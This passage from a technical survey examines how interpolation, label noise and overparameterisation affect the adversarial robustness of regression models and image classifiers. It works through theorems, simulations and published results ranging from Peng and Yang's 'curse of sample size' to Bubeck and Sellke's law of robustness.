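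For example, take 10,000 training points in the unit square and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.05. The attacker's ball is a square with sides of 0.1, so it covers a hundredth of the area and holds about 100 training points. The largest squared value among $m$ normal noise terms is roughly $2\sigma^2\log m$. For $m = 100$ this gives $9.2\sigma^2$, a little above the true average of $7.7\sigma^2$. The table shows the effect of more data if $\beta = 1$ and the fit is exact.

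| Training points | Points in the attacker's ball | Estimation term, $n^{-1/2}$ | Approximate noise term, $2\sigma^2\log m$ | Average largest squared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | $9.2\sigma^2$ | $7.7\sigma^2$ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 | $13.8\sigma^2$ | $11.9\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | $18.4\sigma^2$ | $16.2\sigma^2$ |

With a hundred times as much data, the estimation term falls by a factor of ten, but the noise term roughly doubles because each new training point in the ball gives the attacker another noisy value to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the *curse of sample size*. With enough data, an exact interpolator does worse under attack than a function that outputs zero everywhere, whose error stays bounded.

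The loss of robustness disappears if $\delta$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. But fitting the data that loosely hardly counts as interpolation. The largest of $n$ noise terms is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or around $4\sigma$ for 10,000 points, so even the true function would usually be δ-interpolating. If $\delta$ is a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ and $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the adversarial risk does not go to zero as $n$ grows.

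### Why standard error does not show the cost

Without an attacker, the best interpolators achieve the same rate, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, as the best methods of any kind. One such interpolator is a good smooth fit whose value is changed only at the training points, so that it passes through the noisy labels. A random test input almost never coincides with a training input, so the standard error stays the same. Continuous interpolators can achieve the same rate with a narrow spike at each training point, provided that the spikes narrow fast enough as $n$ grows. An attacker, however, can look for the points where the fit was altered.

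Peng and Yang compared six methods in simulations with a single input. The table gives median squared errors over 100 runs with 80 training points each, where the true function was $x^3 - x$, one of the three they used.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | Error, no attack | Error, $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Does not interpolate | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, altered at the training points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
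| The same, altered at the training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with extreme weight on the nearest points | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows are the most informative because those functions differ only at the training points. Their errors are identical without an attack, but under attack the closest fit has three times the error of the original. The network's figures are much less reliable because its results varied widely between runs. The curse of sample size also appeared. For another true function with $r = 0.1$, increasing the number of training points from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the extreme-weight version's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

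Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. The network had three hidden layers and over 160,000 parameters. Between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its adversarial error at $r = 0.1$ more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The number of parameters never changed, so it can't explain the increase. An attack of this size can change a car's weight by a tenth of the range of weights, which is a real difference between cars and should change the prediction. Some adversarial error is therefore unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why the error grew during training.

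When the network used all seven predictors, longer training did less damage. The theory implies something similar, because the critical radius $n^{-1/d}$ grows with the dimension $d$. Points in a high-dimensional space lie further apart, so a ball of a given radius holds fewer of them.

This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With 50,000 training images, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996, almost the full range of a pixel value. This calculation is rough because images don't fill the cube evenly, but the distances Yang and colleagues measured lead to the same conclusion. At the usual radius, an attacker can't turn a CIFAR-10 test image into any training image with a different label, whether that label is right or wrong. Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating networks are "fundamentally incapable" of robustness to such attacks, which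 is too strong for images. At that radius, a wrong label can do harm only if it affects the network's predictions well beyond the mislabelled image itself.

### Wrong labels in image classifiers

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, offer evidence that networks do spread it. They begin with a theorem for classifiers. Suppose the data lie in $k$ balls of radius $\rho$, each with an equal share of the data and only one true class, and each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. With at least

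$$\frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{p}$$

training points, the probability that every ball contains a wrong label is at least $1-p$. Any classifier that fits all the labels then makes a mistake within $2\rho$ of every input. With ten balls, 1% wrong labels and $p = 0.01$, about 6,900 training points are enough to make every input vulnerable. Again, it makes no difference what kind of classifier it is.

The experiments do not depend on the balls being small. In one, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, and flipped some of the labels. At an intermediate level of pixel noise, a network's robust error rose rapidly as it started to fit the wrong labels, while its standard error stayed very low. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training pictures. When Sanyal and colleagues added wrong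 labels to CIFAR-10 and trained three common architectures on it, robust error rose much faster than standard error in all three.

Label noise only partly explains why networks lack robustness. Sanyal and colleagues found several wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but they acknowledge that networks are far more fragile than these errors could explain, and that removing the errors would not make a network robust.

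Adversarial training seems to stop a network from fitting some wrong labels, but only a small share of them. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training pictures wrong, 994 of which had randomised labels. If they used all 60,000 training pictures, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a tenth of random labels are right by chance. The adversarially trained network must then have fitted roughly seven out of eight of the wrong labels.

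### Rare examples and coarse labels

An unusual picture can be hard to fit even if its label is correct. Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training treats such pictures much like mislabelled ones, and that this explains part of the lost accuracy. If the training set has only one picture of an odd-looking cat, an ordinary network memorises it and recognises a similar cat in the test set. An adversarially trained network may fail to fit the training picture and then misclassify the similar cat.

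They tested this with *self-influence*, which measures how much less likely a network is to classify a training picture correctly when that picture is left out of training. Rare pictures score highly because the network can learn little about them from the rest of the data. The training pictures that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than average. That network also disproportionately misclassified test pictures whose classification depended heavily on a single training picture. These results are correlations, but they are consistent with the idea that memorising raises standard accuracy and lowers robustness.

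Sanyal and colleagues also attribute fragility to poor internal representations, which they illustrate with inputs that lie close to whole numbers on a line. The true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number contain an odd or even number of ones. A classifier that uses these digits cannot fit wrong labels, because it gives every input near the same whole number the same answer. It makes errors on the training data but none on test data, even under attack. A classifier built from intervals can fit every training label by cutting out a tiny interval around each wrong one. It too can have zero standard error, but if it fits every label, its robust error is at least 10%.

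Coarse labels may lead to poor representations in real networks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred fine classes, such as "oak" and "maple", grouped into twenty coarse ones, such as "trees". In the preprint of the paper, Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine labels, then added up the second network's outputs within each group. The network trained on fine labels had a lower robust error at every radius they tried. Both networks used ordinary training and had nearly the same number of parameters. Training on a label such as "tree" doesn't require the network to learn the features that distinguish an oak from a maple, though those features might make its decisions harder to change with small perturbations.

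### Harm without any noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, study linear regression with perfect labels, $y = x^\top\theta^\star$, where $\theta^\star$ has length 1 and the inputs vary equally in every direction. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, but only at right angles to $\theta^\star$, so the true label never changes.

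Split the fitted vector $\hat\theta$ into a part along $\theta^\star$ and a part $\hat\theta_\perp$ at right angles to it. The attacker can exploit only $\hat\theta_\perp$. If the prediction error on an unmodified input is $e$, the attacker can raise its size to $|e| + \varepsilon\|\hat\theta_\perp\|$. Squaring and averaging over inputs gives

$$R_\varepsilon = R + \varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta_\perp\|^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,\|\hat\theta_\perp\|^2 R},$$

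where $R$ is the standard error. The standard error is the squared error along $\theta^\star$ plus $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|^2$, with equal weight on each. Under attack, $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|^2$ counts for more.

The ridge penalty used in the polynomial example shrinks the whole vector. As its weight increases from zero, it at first reduces the error at right angles to $\theta^\star$ faster than it increases the error along $\theta^\star$, which helps against an attacker. Suppose there are many training examples, twice as many coordinates, and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. By the formulas in the paper, the minimum-norm interpolant has a standard error of 0.500 and a robust error of 0.766. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ relative to the average squared error, these become 0.517 and 0.746, so robustness improves slightly more than accuracy worsens. With eight coordinates per example, the interpolant's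 robust error is 1.09, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

The results are different for classification. When Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on simulated data, a ridge penalty and early stopping each lowered both standard and robust error. Exact fitting hurt both accuracy and robustness in that case, so it did not create a conflict between them.

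Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study noisy labels and are more pessimistic about the ridge penalty. They prove that in linear models with more parameters than data, the minimum-norm interpolant is always vulnerable to attack when its overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. A ridge penalty can improve robustness, but they also show that, under certain conditions, no single penalty makes both the standard and the adversarial risk small.

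Hao and Zhang extend their argument to neural networks through the *neural tangent kernel*. In an extremely wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the kernel measures how similar any two inputs are in those features. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) object in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function are so strict that they effectively reduce the network to an ordinary linear model.

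### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can also fit their training data too closely. Rice and colleagues, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), found that after a certain point adversarial training keeps reducing the loss on attacked training pictures but increases it on attacked test pictures. They called this *robust overfitting*. The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the version of the network from before the test loss starts to rise. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, this reduced robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping alone, the original form of adversarial training matched the best methods of the time.

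Researchers have proposed several causes for this decline. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, prove that a very wide network under prolonged adversarial training with squared loss ends up the same as a network trained without attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute much of the decline to the difference between a finite training set and the distribution it comes from. They observed the same decline in a broader form of robust training, where the attacker has one budget for the whole data set instead of one for each picture. Their remedy also lets the attacker change how often different examples occur, within limits, and they report that this reduces the decline.

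A close fit to the training data cannot be the whole cause of robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is fairly mild at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and worse at larger radii. But adversarial training images are harder to fit at larger radii, so if only the closeness of the fit mattered, overfitting should be milder there.

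The training objective may be partly responsible for robust overfitting. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the network minimises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes an attacker that instead maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. However, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, and describes early stopping and averaging the network's weights over time as partial remedies.

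Robust overfitting is different from *catastrophic overfitting*, which occurs when training uses a fast one-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks then suddenly falls to nearly zero.

### Large models that do not interpolate

An exact fit can be harmless if the labels are correct and the classes are well separated. The nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues fits every training label and is robust on the data it covers. For adversarial training, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a sufficiently large network can have almost no adversarial training error and still be robust on new data, under conditions on data quality, class separation and attack size. They prove that such networks exist,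 but not that training finds them. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, which assumes wrong labels within the attacker's reach.

Hou and colleagues give the clearest evidence that, when labels are noisy, exact fitting rather than network size harms robustness. They study the regression problem of Peng and Yang with extremely wide networks and ordinary training. If training stops at the right time, the network reaches the best possible rate for adversarial risk. If training continues until the network interpolates, and the attacker's ball contains more and more training points as the data grow, the adversarial risk grows without limit. Both networks have the same architecture and number of parameters.

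The theorem leaves a wide gap between the recommended stopping time and the time after which it proves harm. With two input coordinates, 10,000 training points and a true function of smoothness 1.5, the recommended stopping time is about 250 in the paper's units, while the proof of harm applies only after about $10^{16}$. Experiments fill in some of the gap. Hou and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on just ten noisy points, and its adversarial risk first fell and then rose as sharp peaks formed at the training points. With more input coordinates, and on medical data about diabetes, the risk rose again but levelled off. The theory also assumes that the network's features stay fixed during training, but in practice networks learn them.

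An engineer who finds that a large network has fitted noise can therefore stop training earlier or add a penalty before trying a smaller network. The best time to stop depends on whether the aim is accuracy or robustness. In Peng and Yang's experiment with cars, the median adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and the median standard error at epoch 30, so choosing the network with the best standard accuracy would mean training for too long to get the best robustness.

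Avoiding interpolation does not restore the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Sanyal and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 was far from interpolating its training data, reaching only 86.03% accuracy on the unmodified training images. Its test accuracy was 81.62%, compared with 95.25% for an ordinary network that fitted almost all of the training images. Hassani and Javanmard found that extra parameters can raise robust error under strong attacks even in adversarially trained models that do not interpolate.

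## Does robust error rise as parameters are added in models that can be solved exactly?

Theorists can calculate robust error from a model's size and training data for linear models and for networks that train only their last layer, but not for deep networks in general. They let the numbers of input dimensions, training examples and parameters grow while keeping the ratios between them fixed. Random fluctuations then average out, and the error approaches a value that depends only on those ratios, the noise and the strength of the attack. Theorists can therefore work out how robust error changes with the number of parameters without training any models.

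### The robust loss of a linear predictor

A linear predictor outputs $x^\top\theta$. Suppose an attacker can change $x$ by any $\delta$ of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$. The prediction then changes by $\delta^\top\theta$. This change is largest, at $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, when $\delta$ points along $\theta$ or directly against it, and the attacker picks whichever direction pushes the prediction further from the label. If $e$ is the residual, or label minus prediction, the worst squared loss is

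$$\big(|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

If the residual is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average of $|e|$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Expanding the square and averaging over inputs gives

$$L_{\text{rob}} = s^2 + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\, s\sqrt{2/\pi} + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

This formula appears in Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, for inputs whose coordinates are independent and normal. The first term is the standard loss. The other two grow with the length of $\theta$, so two predictors can rank one way on standard loss and the other way under attack. Here are two examples with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

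| Residual standard deviation $s$ | Length of $\theta$ | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The predictor with $s = 0.4$ fits better but is less robust. Extra parameters can therefore lower the standard loss while raising the robust loss, if they improve the fit but make $\theta$ longer.

### Adding parameters to linear regression

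Javanmard and colleagues study $n$ training examples with $p$ inputs each, and one parameter per input. The labels are $x^\top\theta_0$ plus normal noise. Suppose that $\theta_0$ has length 1 and that the noise has variance 1. Without adversarial training, the fit $\hat\theta$ is ordinary least squares when $p < n$ and the minimum-norm interpolant when $p > n$. Its error and length have simple limits. With $\kappa = p/n$, they are

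$$s^2 = \|\hat\theta\|^2 = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \quad (\kappa<1), \qquad s^2 = 2 - \frac1\kappa + \frac{1}{\kappa-1}, \quad \|\hat\theta\|^2 = \frac1\kappa + \frac{1}{\kappa-1} \quad (\kappa>1).$$

Putting these into the robust loss formula with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives the following values. The standard loss includes label noise, so it can't fall below 1.

| Parameters per example, $p/n$ | Length of $\hat\theta$ | Standard loss | Robust loss |
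|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 10.00 | 20.48 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 2.50 | 4.42 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.01 | 2.58 |
| Very large | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both losses peak around $p = n$, where the model can only just fit the noise and needs very large parameters to do it. Past the peak, the robust loss falls towards 2, which is the loss from always predicting zero. A model fitted to almost unlimited data recovers $\theta_0$ but has a robust loss of 2.05. The huge model's robust loss is slightly lower only because its predictions are close to zero.

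Adversarial training doesn't remove the conflict, even with unlimited data. The formulas of Javanmard and colleagues give about $0.52\,\theta_0$ as the linear predictor with the lowest robust loss in this example. Its robust loss falls from 2.05 to 1.76, but its standard loss rises from 1.00 to 1.23. The conflict arises because the attacker can move an input along $\theta_0$, which changes the true value, while the loss still compares the prediction with the old label. Scarce data and surplus parameters therefore can't explain it. These attacks violate the consistency condition of Raghunathan and colleagues, and no linear predictor minimises both losses.

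With limited data, Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training at small and moderate radii lowers the standard loss when there are more parameters than examples. With ten examples per parameter, the standard loss barely changes at first and then rises with the radius. This is almost the reverse of what one might expect from the overparameterisation account. Robust training did harm in the linear problem of Raghunathan and colleagues because data were scarce, but in that problem the inputs varied more in some directions than in others and the attacks never changed the true value. Neither is true of the model Javanmard and colleagues study. *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) likewise separates regimes of linear regression where robustness costs no accuracy from those where a trade-off may be unavoidable.

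Javanmard and colleagues also plot the standard loss of adversarially trained models against $p/n$. The loss still peaks and then falls. The peak is near $p = n$ for weak attacks and moves to larger $p/n$ as the attack gets stronger. The lowest standard loss is always on the side with fewer parameters.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on large parameters

Adversarial training can improve accuracy when $p > n$ because the robust loss penalises the length of $\theta$. If a model fits every training label exactly, its residuals are zero and its training loss under attack is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$. The minimum-norm interpolant therefore has the lowest adversarial training loss among exact fits.

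Adversarial training may even keep the exact fit. Moving away from that fit by a small amount raises the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$ times the misfit, while the shorter $\theta$ this allows lowers it in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ times the misfit. For a given training set, the increase is larger whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The ridge penalty, by contrast, leaves some misfit at any positive strength. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also connects adversarial training with methods that shrink parameters and with minimum-norm interpolation.

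Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, make the stronger claim that overparameterisation in a simple model can cause a gap between accuracy and robustness "no matter how small the perturbation is". Their model has noiseless linear labels and more parameters than examples. They prove that if each input coordinate is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, it is very likely that infinitely many parameter vectors fit the training data exactly, and that the test loss of these vectors can be arbitrarily large.

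They then show that adversarial training favours small parameter vectors. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes every input coordinate by $\varepsilon$, which moves the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Training against this attack is equivalent to the LASSO, a standard method that penalises that sum and tends to set many parameters to zero. Training against an $\ell_2$ attack is equivalent to ridge regression. If only a few of the true parameters are nonzero, and the inputs meet a further condition, the distance between the $\ell_\infty$-trained model and the truth is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

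As the perturbation shrinks, the adversarially trained model approaches the true one, and it has both low standard loss and low robust loss. Deng and colleagues prove a gap between this model and an arbitrarily bad exact fit, which is worse on both measures. Gradient descent started from zero would not reach such a fit, because it ends at the minimum-norm interpolant. The result shows that surplus parameters leave room for fragile solutions, but not that robust training has to reduce accuracy. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, wider and deeper networks were more accurate both with and without attacks, though the amount of robust accuracy given up for standard accuracy also grew.

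### Random features

In linear regression, $p$ counts both parameters and inputs, so each new parameter comes with a new input for the attacker to change. Hassani and Javanmard (2024), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the two with a random-features model. The true function is $x^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ has length 1, and the labels have noise of variance $\tau^2$. There are $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, and the model is

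$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^N \theta_\ell\, \sigma(w_\ell^\top x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \max(t,0) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This is a two-layer network with $N$ hidden units. The vectors $w_\ell$ have length 1 and fixed random directions, and training adjusts only $\theta$. $N$ can therefore increase without changing the number of inputs. Training is adversarial, with squared loss and an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon$, and testing uses the same radius. The main theorem gives the limit of the robust loss in terms of $N/n$, $n/d$, $\tau^2$ and $\varepsilon$, but computing it requires solving a small optimisation problem numerically. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples agree closely with the formula.

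The number of features that gives the lowest robust loss depends on the attack:

| Examples per input, $n/d$ | Noise variance $\tau^2$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Where the robust loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Almost 0 | As $N/n$ grows without limit |
| 3 | 0 | Up to 0.5 | At a finite $N/n$ above 1 |
| 3 | All values tested | 1 or more | As $N/n$ approaches 0 |

With almost no attack, adding features eventually helps, as in ordinary double descent. With a moderate attack, some overparameterisation helps, but too much hurts. With a strong attack, the loss rises as features are added, peaks at some $N/n$ above 1 and then falls, but never below its starting value of $1+\tau^2$, which is the loss from always predicting zero. Hassani and Javanmard find it surprising that an adversarially trained model of any size does worse than this trivial predictor.

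This result is less surprising given how strong the attack is. The true value $x^\top\beta$ has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$ can shift it by 1. If $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the robust loss formula for linear predictors gives a minimum loss of about 1.499 even when $\beta$ is known, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. At $\varepsilon = 2$, zero is the best linear predictor. There is almost nothing to gain from learning, so even a small error due to limited data makes the trained model worse than zero. A strong enough ridge penalty could prevent this by shrinking the model to zero, but Hassani and Javanmard analyse adversarial training without one. The strong-attack results are therefore weak evidence that extra parameters are harmful in themselves.

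The results for weak attacks are better evidence. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can shift the true value by only a tenth of its standard deviation. In one set of curves at this radius, robust loss is lowest with fewer features than examples whenever there are at least ten examples per input. In another set, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input, robust loss rises over the whole range of $N/n$.

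A model with fewer features than examples can still be large here. With 100 examples per input dimension, a model with a tenth as many features as examples has ten features per input dimension, which is plenty for a linear function. Its advantage can't come from having too little capacity to fit a complicated function, and adding features beyond what the task needs does harm. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which concerns how smooth an interpolating model can be, because a model trained against attacks doesn't have to interpolate.

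### Counting only attacks that keep the true label

All the robust losses so far include attacks that change the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) exclude these attacks in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They study classification, where the true label of an input $z$ is the sign of $w_\star^\top z$. They call an attack $\delta$ *consistent* if it leaves the score $w_\star^\top z$ unchanged, so $\delta$ must be perpendicular to $w_\star$. This condition is stricter than preserving the label, so their measures can understate a model's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks.

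The restriction to consistent attacks matters even for a perfect classifier. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that the score $w_\star^\top z$ has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. About 38% of inputs have a score between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so a classifier identical to the true rule has an ordinary robust error of about 38%. Its consistent robust error is zero, because no consistent attack can make it misclassify an input.

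For other linear classifiers with weights $\hat w$, noiseless labels and $\ell_2$ attacks, the consistent robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller radius $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is the sine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$. Better alignment with the true rule shrinks $\rho$, which gives protection against consistent attacks that ordinary robust error doesn't fully capture.

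To study overparameterisation, Vilucchio and colleagues let the classifier see $p$ features made from the $d$ coordinates of $z$. When $p$ is larger than $d$, the first $d$ features are noisy copies of those coordinates and the rest contain only noise. The attacker changes $z$, and the classifier has one weight per feature. They use adversarial training with a ridge penalty, and tune both the penalty and the training radius. As $p/n$ increases over the range they plot, three measures behave as follows:

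| Measure | What it counts | Change as features are added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust error | Inputs misclassified after any allowed attack | Roughly flat or slightly up |
| Consistent boundary error | Inputs classified correctly until a consistent attack | Roughly flat or slightly up |
| Consistent robust error | Inputs misclassified before or after a consistent attack | Down, and faster with more data |

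The two consistent measures can move in opposite directions because, by the identity behind TRADES, consistent robust error is the standard error plus the consistent boundary error. If the boundary error rises, the robust error can still fall, provided the standard error falls by more. For instance, if a larger model cuts the standard error from 20% to 12% and raises the boundary error from 10% to 14%, its consistent robust error falls from 30% to 26%. Someone who cares how often the system is wrong under attack should prefer the larger model, while someone who looks only at how often attacks turn right answers into wrong ones would call it less robust.

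Changing the measure can also make the larger model look worse instead of better. In the linear regression example, at a radius of 0.5, the ordinary robust loss was slightly lower with very many parameters per example (2.00) than with very few (2.05). If the attacker can move inputs only at right angles to $\theta_0$, as in the analysis by Donhauser and colleagues, the loss is still 2.00 for the huge model but falls to 1.00 for the small one. The small model has recovered $\theta_0$, so these attacks can't affect it, while the huge model's predictions are still close to zero.

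In the model of Vilucchio and colleagues, extra features help partly by giving the classifier better information about $z$, and not only by adding parameters to adjust. Each feature has noise of variance $1/p$, so when $p > d$, increasing $p$ makes the informative features less noisy.

They also derive that both consistent trends eventually reverse as $p/n$ grows without limit, with the robust error rising and the boundary error falling. In their derivation, the classifier's alignment with the true rule shrinks to zero, so its predictions become no better than chance. This is doubtful for the model they define, because as $p$ grows, the informative features lose their noise and the other features together act much like a ridge penalty of fixed strength. With a fixed number of examples per hidden coordinate, the classifier should still learn part of the rule.

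Their experiments do support the pattern in the finite range. They trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on data from the same model, with up to eight features per training example. As they added features, ordinary robust error and consistent boundary error rose, while consistent robust error fell. With features derived from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, boundary error again rose, but consistent robust error went up or down depending on the amount of data.

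### What the solvable models leave out

The inputs in these models are normally distributed, so many lie close to the true decision boundary, and attacks often change the right answer. The image classes that Yang and colleagues measured, however, are well separated at the usual radii. Consistent measures are therefore probably a better guide for image classifiers, at least when the radius is small.

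A more serious limitation is that the solvable models don't learn their features. In the random-features model, almost every hidden unit responds to changes in directions that have nothing to do with $\beta$. Training can only choose $\theta$ so that these responses cancel or stay small. A network that also trained its first layer could represent the true function with two units, because

$$\sigma(\beta^\top x) - \sigma(-\beta^\top x) = \beta^\top x.$$

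The network could give all its other units a weight of zero, and changes at right angles to $\beta$ would then have no effect on its output, however many units it had. The formulas don't show whether adversarial training would find this solution, or whether extra units would make it easier or harder to find. Vilucchio and colleagues did train the first layer of their two-layer network, but they varied the number of input features and kept 256 hidden units throughout, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a network gets wider.

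## Why do other theorems say that robustness needs more parameters?

In Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, adding more parameters than the task needed raised the robust loss. Other theorems seem to imply the opposite. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model fitting noisy data can be smooth only if it has far more parameters than data points.

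A model with about $n$ parameters can usually fit $n$ training labels, because $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns usually have a solution. Bubeck and Sellke show that fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, because an attacker who moves an input by a Euclidean distance $r$ can change the output by at most $Lr$.

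### The law of robustness

Take $n$ training pairs with labels between $-1$ and $1$, and consider every function $f$ that a model with $p$ parameters can represent. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once we know the input, which is the part of the label that no function of the input can predict. Apart from constants and logarithms, the law states that with high probability every $f$ in the class satisfies

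$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level (not a perturbation radius). Even the true function has a training error of about $\sigma^2$, so a model that gets below this has fitted some of the noise. For an exact fit, $\epsilon = \sigma^2$, so the factor in front of the square root is $\sigma$.

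The theorem requires noise because without it the true function might be smooth and belong to a small class, which would then contain a perfect smooth fit. It also requires that the parameters be limited in size and that small changes to them have small effects on the function. Otherwise, a single parameter with unlimited digits could encode an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this kind of encoding to construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits three quarters of a set of random labels and is far smoother than the law would allow.

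The remaining condition, *isoperimetry*, concerns the inputs. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c$ if every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

In high dimensions, a smooth function is then nearly constant on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere and normally distributed points with equal variance in every direction both have this property. With 3,072 coordinates, $c=1$ and inputs of length about 1, a function with $L=1$ typically differs from its mean by only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018.

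Pictures of cats and trucks form separate clusters, and a smooth function can easily take different values on the two. The theorem allows for this because it also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. The function may have a different mean on each cluster, and the difficulty is in fitting the noise within a cluster.

### Why it takes a large class to fit noise smoothly

Suppose each label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $f$ has to match all of them. If the mean of $f$ is zero or less, $f$ must exceed its mean by at least 1 at the roughly half of the points labelled $+1$. If the mean is positive, the same argument works for the points labelled $-1$. By isoperimetry, the chance of this at any one point is at most $2\exp(-d/2cL^2)$. The points are independent, so the chance at all of them is roughly $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, leaving out constants in the exponent.

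A given smooth function therefore almost never fits the noise. But a class of $N$ functions has $N$ attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big).$$

A model with real-valued parameters contains infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter settings give nearly the same function, so a fine grid of settings is enough to approximate every function in the model. For this grid, $\log N$ is about $p$ times a logarithmic factor. The chance of success is then negligible unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

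The argument covers every function in the class, regardless of which one training produces. It also limits what compression can achieve. If someone trains a large network and then keeps only $s$ nonzero parameters, $s$ replaces $p$ in the bound, and the original network's size enters only through a logarithm.

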